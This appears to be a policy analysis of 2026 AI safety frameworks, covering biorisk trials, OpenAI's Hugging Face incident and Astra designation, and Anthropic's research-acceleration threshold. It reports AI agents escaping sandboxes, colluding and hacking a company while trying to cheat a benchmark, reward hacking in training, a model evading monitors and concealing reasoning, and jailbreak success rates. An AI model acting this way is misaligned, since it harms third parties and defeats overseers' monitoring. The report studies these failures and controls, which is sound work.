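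Anthropic's 2026 trials improved on earlier evidence in one respect, by including biologists with doctorates. Those who had a model's help writing virology plans scored 0.64 on average, and those who had only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. No plan was fully workable. This is fairly good evidence that models help experts write plans, but it doesn't show whether a team could carry one out. CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist over a whole project.

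Anthropic came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 in September. Its case relied heavily on experts who found the model's strategic judgement and original ideas inadequate. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the exercises, so a different panel could easily change the finding of "not yet".

Anthropic implemented the controls for CB-1 through two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release, Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

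### The dispute over precaution

Critics can point out that developers restricted their products in 2025 because they could not rule out risks, and that the later laboratory trial, which gave participants access to Opus 4, found no significant effect. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that warnings of catastrophe rest on "limited evidence and theoretical problems" and informed people still disagree about how worried to be. Some scientists caution that tighter limits could slow medical advances such as drug discovery, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

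It is unclear how much research the controls have hindered. Filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, but there seems to be no public measurement of the work lost as a result. The versions without blocking should reduce this loss for researchers approved to use them, but students and small laboratories without approval are more likely to be affected.

Other critics think the controls are too weak. The biosecurity experts in SFist's report obtained detailed and dangerous advice from several chatbots, and one compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". In the study of written tasks, nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. This also bears on the complaint about research, because a filter that determined people can get around prevents only a small share of the expected harm but hinders honest researchers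 who accept its refusals as much as an effective filter would.

One argument for acting early is that trials take a long time. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), says that four people worked on the study for over a year and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session and almost nine months after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that waited for the trial before starting would have been delayed further. Using safeguards early also gives developers a chance to reduce needless refusals.

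A company can loosen a filter later, but nobody can undo an epidemic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and practised forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when respondents imagined a new trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI models and 5 per cent succeeded without them.

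If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion of expected damage a year. A board that thought this uplift only 10 per cent likely would still face $400 million, before allowing for how much of it one company's filters could prevent. These are guesses, and the same forecasters greatly overestimated how many people in the trial's group with models would finish. Their median prediction was 27 per cent, about five times the real figure, and the virologists among them predicted 40 per cent. But the estimate could be several times too high and still justify a cheap control.

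The defenders have the better case on the 2025 decisions, because Anthropic's blocking was narrow and both companies could reverse their controls. The defenders' argument about time is weaker as a reason to keep controls indefinitely, because there will always be a newer model that no trial has tested. A developer that acts on doubt should also pay for research that could resolve it. More than a year and a half after the Opus 4 decision, developers' published laboratory studies are tiny. Anthropic's only study in the comparison above had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift.

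### Designing a trial that could change a decision

A trial should be large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would change what the company does. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting effects of different sizes at the usual 5 per cent significance level, if 6.6 per cent of novices again succeed with the internet alone.

| Success with models | Size of effect | Participants in total |
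|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 1.42 times | About 3,000 |
| 13.2% | Double | About 640 |
| 21.6% | 15 points higher | About 160 |

A trial the size of Active Site's could probably detect a rise of 15 percentage points, which METR's author gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A company that wanted to remove a control would need a far larger trial, because it would also have to rule out modest uplift. Counting the steps each participant completes, and not only who finishes, would give more information from the same number of people. Money seems a smaller obstacle than staff. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark.

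A trial's participants should match the people described in the threshold. Half of those in the 2025 trial studied subjects outside the biological sciences, while OpenAI's High level concerns people with a basic relevant background. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Participants should also have enough practice with the models to use them well. A trial for CB-2 would need teams of experts, who are harder to recruit, and a safe way to measure success at something new. METR's author wants pilot studies of this kind to begin now.

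The same author proposes running trials at least every six months, each covering several models, and using quicker benchmarks for releases in between. Another option is a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models arrive. The six-month schedule suits only models that the developer can still restrict after release. If the developer plans to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, the trial has to finish before release, because a later finding of dangerous uplift would come too late to change it.

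## How OpenAI acted on an incident and a crossing in 2026

OpenAI tightened the controls on its models in the summer of 2026 for two separate reasons. In July, agents it was testing broke into another company's systems. In August, it concluded that Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical capability level for cybersecurity. The break-in and the conclusion about Astra came less than four weeks apart, and OpenAI announced many of its responses together, so working out which reason prompted which control takes some care.

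### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In July OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

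The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release, while agents running on Sol played a smaller part. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the benchmark, mostly on its hardest tasks, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The 22 per cent of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with each other. METR, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents communicating without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

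OpenAI had several warnings, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out by date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI opens a security investigation and makes repairs |
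| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Stopping the test on 27 June would have given OpenAI two weeks to deal with the problem before the break-in began. The staff on call already knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" them.

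The account of May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and its partner Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined only the period from 7 to 13 July. But OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings, and OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that it had failed to act on.

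OpenAI immediately deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it halted any use of frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the halted work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the new restrictions slowed research and said it was regularly briefing its board's Safety and Security Committee on them. OpenAI took all of these steps before anyone there had suggested that a model might be Critical.

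### The doubt about Astra

OpenAI decided on its precautionary designation of Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and announced it the next day. The designation was not a response to anything Astra had done.

Besides isolating Astra more strictly and encrypting its weights, OpenAI began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and tests. It arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model, and drew up security recommendations for outside testers. These recommendations made sense after July, when the danger had come from testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

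On 18 August OpenAI published its fullest account of the new controls, covering both the incident and Astra. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and began releasing the model two days later.

### Which trigger prompted which control

The table separates the two triggers as far as OpenAI's dates and explanations allow.

| Control | Main trigger | When it began | Reported cost |
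|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Incident | Immediately after OpenAI found the break-in | Slower research |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Incident | Probably by 4 August | Two weeks of this training |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | Both | Before 18 August; lifted on 28 August | Delay to future versions of Astra |
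| Stronger isolation of risky work | Incident; Astra's capability for the strictest level | In the weeks after the incident | Many Astra projects still halted on 18 August |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Incident | By 18 August | Roughly 20% of the compute monitored |
| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra | Capability | 7 August | Part of the same 20% estimate |
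| 30-minute limits on alerts and reviews | Incident | By 18 August | No figure |
| Encryption of Astra's weights | Capability | 7 August | No figure |
| Restricted access to advanced cyber features | Capability | At release, 3 September | Some legitimate security work blocked |

The two-week pause is the hardest to attribute to one cause. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra, and told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen the systems it trains models on. The dates also suggest that the incident was the cause. OpenAI's wording on 18 August implies that the two weeks were already over, so the pause probably began by 4 August, before the decision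 about Astra.

Pausing reinforcement learning in particular was sensible because this kind of training can teach a model to cheat. If an agent gets the right answer by breaking out of its task and the grader doesn't notice, the agent is rewarded and becomes more likely to do it again. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run that had helped produce the research model. During that run, agents increasingly probed the surrounding computer systems for answers and were sometimes rewarded for it.

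This also explains why OpenAI held back its largest run for longer. The incident showed that training could strengthen a dangerous habit, and Astra's results showed that the next model to acquire the habit might be far better at hacking. During the delay, OpenAI trained models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved, and it set stricter requirements for the large run. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments after 28 August.

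#### Monitoring and the 30-minute limits

OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs before July, but not the tests from which the agents escaped. In the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token. Anything suspicious goes to other AI models, which examine the agent's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

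This rule applies the "cannot rule out" standard to behaviour. The standard is easier to defend here than for a capability threshold, because pausing one run for a few hours causes little disruption and staff can then restart it.

An hour would probably have been fast enough in July. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the replay was a generous test because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour, and they might do worse against something new. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff on call did not act on the one on 27 June.

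Monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's cost of running the models it monitors, though the proportion varies a good deal between kinds of work. OpenAI has not given a figure for the lost training time, which may well have cost more than the monitoring.

### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

To release Astra, OpenAI had to conclude that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered both that malicious customers could use Astra to attack others and that the model could take harmful actions nobody had authorised, as the agents did in July.

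OpenAI's main defence against malicious customers is to train Astra to refuse their requests. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage if these prompts resemble those in the system card, which OpenAI says it designed to defeat earlier models. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent is also not impressive by itself. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.915⁸ is about 51 per cent).

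In practice an attacker also has to get past separate filters, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to give approved defenders access later. These restrictions have drawbacks, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. They prevent some businesses and public agencies from using Astra to find weaknesses in their own systems. The safety checks can also interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

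Part of the evidence on unauthorised action comes from a test based on the July incident, in which OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach these targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 48 per cent for Sol in what appears to be the same test.) In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

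A score of zero on one test does not rule out the behaviour being tested. A model that made no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3 per cent. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task in simulations with its cyber safeguards off.

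Monitoring is meant to catch whatever training fails to prevent, but Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage without being noticed, the model sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI says it saw this mainly when it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol overall.

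OpenAI's best argument for release is that the agents in July worked under very different conditions from those customers get. When it tested models with the instructions and software from its products, their tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. A Critical model with safeguards could therefore be less dangerous than a High model without them. This argument is fairly persuasive about the risk from ordinary customers, since OpenAI can watch accounts, restrict features and withdraw access. It is less persuasive about what Astra might do by itself, because there OpenAI relies on tests that the model may recognise and monitors that it can sometimes evade.

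The framework calls for a halt at Critical, but in late August OpenAI set new requirements and restarted the large run before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, so the confirmation didn't stop any training. Outsiders who waited for the confirmed designation would have heard about it two days before the release.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began looking at the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had not noticed anything suspicious until 11 days after the agents returned to the internet.

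OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This pause was broader than the summer one, which had covered only some reinforcement learning. In an essay described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI later said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". The trigger was again behaviour, together with a failed control, and no model had crossed a new threshold.

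OpenAI's response had clearly changed since June, when staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to agents that were misusing an internal service. In September, the company halted most frontier work for 11 days because one model had limited access to the internet. The monitors had worked, but the isolation that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening still had a gap, and the company had to find out whether there were others.

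On 28 September, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

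OpenAI stopped this release because of new evidence about the model's behaviour. A capability rating alone would not have stopped it, because OpenAI had already put a Critical model on sale with safeguards. The decision also makes OpenAI's case for releasing the original Astra somewhat more credible, since it shows that alignment test results can lead the company to stop the release of a flagship product. By mid-November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical for cybersecurity.

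### The safeguards in November

OpenAI described its revised safeguards on 18 November. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its own models try to break out of the sandboxes. A model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before release. The first review is particularly important because employees can give a model access to the internet and to the company's systems. OpenAI then depends more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring than on isolation.

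The company had also come to rely less on people responding quickly. If a research model reaches the internet, the system now automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI work, on 9 November, according to its *Safety* page. Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models stops too, so they can't keep running without a way to stop them.

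OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to breach. It said that employees could propose incidents for public disclosure and that disagreements would go to its Safety Advisory Group, so the company still largely decides what outsiders learn. On the same day, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and was asking a court to order safeguards. OpenAI had said in July that it had found no other activity as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. Both claims could be true if most of the 80 incidents were minor.

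KTVU lists three disclosures of similar incidents at other developers. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had broken into another company after a mistake in a test set-up at Irregular gave the model internet access. On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. In August Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When it later delayed training for six weeks, it said it would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

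### Did the threshold come too late?

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High when Sol's agents took part in the July break-in. The research model that did most of the damage wasn't rated Critical either, since Astra was the first model to get that rating. If models below Critical can break into a real company without anyone directing them, OpenAI's highest threshold seems to take effect too late.

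The research model is a better example for this argument than Sol. Sol's agents repeated an attack that others had worked out and copied some private test data, which is far short of planning the break-in. The research model's agents found unknown flaws in real systems and combined them without human guidance, which sounds a lot like the Critical definition. It isn't clear that the model met that definition, because the threshold describes what a single model can do, and hundreds of agents had pooled their work and used enormous amounts of computing power. It is also uncertain whether the systems they attacked were "hardened".

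OpenAI replies that the testing was at fault. It believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had left them off to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors were not running on these tests, and its staff let the activity continue after an alert. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, OpenAI had the right controls but failed to use them, so a lower threshold would have added little protection.

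"Misconfigured" describes Meta's incident and OpenAI's September incident better than OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI had tested the July sandbox, and the agents got through by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company's mistakes were trusting the sandbox too much and leaving the agents unwatched. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

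The reply is right about the immediate cause, but it only partly answers the criticism because it doesn't explain why OpenAI had no monitors on these tests. OpenAI's framework required safeguards throughout development only at Critical. At High, it required protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use. A test with 1,200 agents arguably counts as such use, but OpenAI evidently didn't treat it that way. The problem was that reaching High triggered too little protection during development, though the definition of High may have been sound.

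Relying on thresholds has a more basic problem here, because OpenAI was running the tests partly to find out how capable the research model was. Controls that start only after a test shows that a model is dangerous can't protect anyone during the test, when the model's usual safeguards may be off. A developer therefore has to choose the controls for a test in advance, assuming the model might do very well.

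OpenAI required monitoring for all training and tests with tools that involve models at Sol's level or above. This is in effect another threshold, which triggers a single control early in development. It would have covered the July tests, and it follows the principle that cheaper and reversible controls need less evidence. Lowering the Critical threshold to cover Sol would have been a clumsy solution, because OpenAI would have had to hold every model at Sol's level to the standard it now applies to Astra. Outsiders would also have learned less from a Critical rating about what a model could do.

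The threshold for protecting development came too late, but the July break-in is poor evidence against capability thresholds in general. A capability finding about Astra led OpenAI to tighten controls before the model had caused any known harm. It is unclear how much the threshold contributed, because OpenAI had already spent more than two weeks repairing its systems when it made that finding, and it might have acted more slowly without the break-in.

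### Incidents as a trigger

A company could also commit in advance to add controls after an incident, whatever its capability tests show. The evidence from an incident is hard to dispute. After July, OpenAI didn't have to estimate whether agents could escape the sandbox or settle the meaning of "many" or "hardened" before responding.

The disadvantage of responding to incidents is that someone may already have been harmed. A company also has to notice an incident before it can respond, and companies that search harder will find more. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by searching its old records, while Google's became public about four months after they happened, and only when a newspaper asked. Boards or regulators that judged developers by the number of incidents they reported would reward those that didn't search.

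It would be better to act on near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox but does no damage. OpenAI is developing rules of this kind. Its technical report describes thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, which set out when staff should contain a model immediately, when they should correct the problem during training and when they can leave it until the next run. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Under such rules, the staff on call on 27 June would have had less freedom to let the test continue. But the thresholds depend on how severe the behaviour is, so outsiders will be able to check whether OpenAI follows them only if it defines severity more precisely than it defined its capability levels.

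Triggers based on behaviour cannot replace capability thresholds. Nothing in Astra's behaviour would have justified encrypting its weights in August, yet thieves could have copied them however well the model behaved. Behaviour also becomes a less reliable signal as models get better at hiding what they are doing, and OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes do this when told to. But a capability threshold could not have shown that GPT-6.1 Astra was less fit for release than the Critical model already on sale.

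## How Anthropic declared a threshold met on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met its AI research threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company can only estimate such a doubling from trends, and it based its decision on what it expected of models it had yet to build or release. It had no demonstration like the one that preceded OpenAI's decision to call Astra Critical, when experts watched the model build working attacks.

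### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic disclosed the decision in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. It filed the first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, that version warned that AI-assisted research could improve the company's models faster than it could develop matching safety measures. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November and 10 November. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* describes the first amendment as mainly filling in missing financial figures, but the passage on the threshold also changed.

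*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released between the two amendments. The table combines its quotations with two earlier statements, one reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and the other in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi).

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
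|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The speed-up was at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had happened before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
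| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic wrote that its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It said it was still assessing the data and working out what the decision implied. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

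### One model and a whole research programme

The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent because they concern different ways to meet the threshold. One way is for a model to replace all of Anthropic's research staff, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so. The other is a doubled pace of progress, which a laboratory could reach with several models that each speed up some of the work, even if none of them could run the laboratory alone.

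The statements also concern different times. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 as it was at release, whereas the policy lets the company declare a doubling it expects but hasn't yet seen.

So both can be true, but the wording is still awkward. The doubling test measures progress across a series of models, and it is hard to see how any one model could pass or fail it. A customer who read only the system card would also have thought that Anthropic was below the threshold, a day before the company told investors the opposite.

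### The index of work that Claude leads

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, criticised the company over this figure in October. Amodei answered that the figure reflected ordinary business, according to thezvi.

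The index rose sharply, from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but it doesn't measure pace. If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work completely and people did the other 74 per cent as before, the same staff would get through about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). On these assumptions, Claude would have to take over half the work to double the pace.

The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, but it could also be smaller. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, a reader objects that measures like this ignore how AI changes what work a company does. If researchers ask Claude to run hundreds of minor checks that nobody would have done by hand, Claude's share of the work rises, but the important experiments may take as long as before.

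Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. If the rating model overrates Claude's role, the index will be too high, and a change in how much it overrates that role could look like progress. Having people rate a random sample would be an easy way to check. The index is decent evidence that Claude's role has grown a lot, but weak evidence about how much faster the company's models are improving.

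### What staff said about their own work

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect. Those with access to its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR collected the figures during its review from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system.

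Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it doesn't mean that the models improve 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times faster, while the other half is spent waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or 54 per cent, of its former time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

The accuracy of the figure is also doubtful. People have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and the heaviest users of the newest model may well be the people who find it most helpful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. These criticisms apply at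 least as much to an informal poll. The trend in the answers is probably more informative than their level, because the same biases would affect both rounds.

### METR's estimate of the pace

The best public evidence on the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

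METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), or nearly two years of former progress in one year. If the interval fairly reflects what METR should believe, there is a roughly 40 per cent chance that the true figure is 2 or more.

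Other reasonable analyses put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gain, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It limited this judgement to well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work may not have sped up as much.

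Outsiders couldn't have produced this estimate from published results because METR included scores from three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

#### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on missing material. METR admitted that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than METR considers ideal.

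Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

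McCandlish has a point about methods, because if a use of Claude doubled the speed of research, publishing it would probably encourage rivals to copy it. The argument is weaker for evidence that shows how fast Anthropic is moving but not the methods it uses.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor of just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

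"Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97 but is misleading. Nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2 per cent, so the private figures put Anthropic at about the threshold. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by 15 July, the date the report covered, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the dispute was only about the threshold.

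### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. This is hard to establish because a fast-growing company hires people and buys computers while it improves its models, and Anthropic can't rerun the year without Claude to measure Claude's effect.

Suppose the pace doubles in a year when the company also expands its staff and computing power faster than usual. If that expansion alone would have raised the pace by 20 per cent, AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If the expansion alone would have raised it by 50 per cent, AI multiplied it by only about 1.3. The company sees the same doubling in both cases, so it has to work out AI's contribution from estimates of how much each extra researcher or computer helps.

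METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic still used more compute each year, but growth at the usual rate can't explain an unusual rise in pace. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this substantially uncertain.

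Whether that is enough depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with both the fastest extended progress the company has made without significant help from AI and the progress it would expect now without such help. On METR's estimate, the current pace is 1.9 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, other factors account for 0.18, so the company would now be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate without AI. Its actual pace is about 1.6 times that (1.9 ÷ 1.18). To have doubled by this second comparison, Anthropic would need a pace of about 2.4 times the old rate.

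This may explain some of the disagreement about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside the policy, thought the company appeared to have crossed it. Someone who insisted on the second comparison could accept every number in the report and still think the company was some way short of it.

Computing power complicates the split in another way. Research agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, and a company with more chips can run more agents. If running twice as many copies of Claude speeds up research, both AI and compute contributed, and there is no obviously correct way to divide the speed-up between them. Anthropic does not have to give an exact share, though, because the policy's wording is "substantial part".

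### What the policy called for

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. The policy sets out plans for the company, and Anthropic had begun or finished several of them before November.

| Plan at the threshold | What Anthropic had reported by the end of November |
|---|---|
| Record critical AI development work, and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models | Monitoring of internal use, including some training and tests, described in the August risk report |
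| Pursue ambitious security research | Restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and over 18,000 internal security issues fixed |
| Assess models' alignment systematically | More staff for alignment, and changes to training data and tasks |
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than paid outsiders do | Goal completed on 6 October |
| Publish risk reports with outside review | METR's review of the August report |

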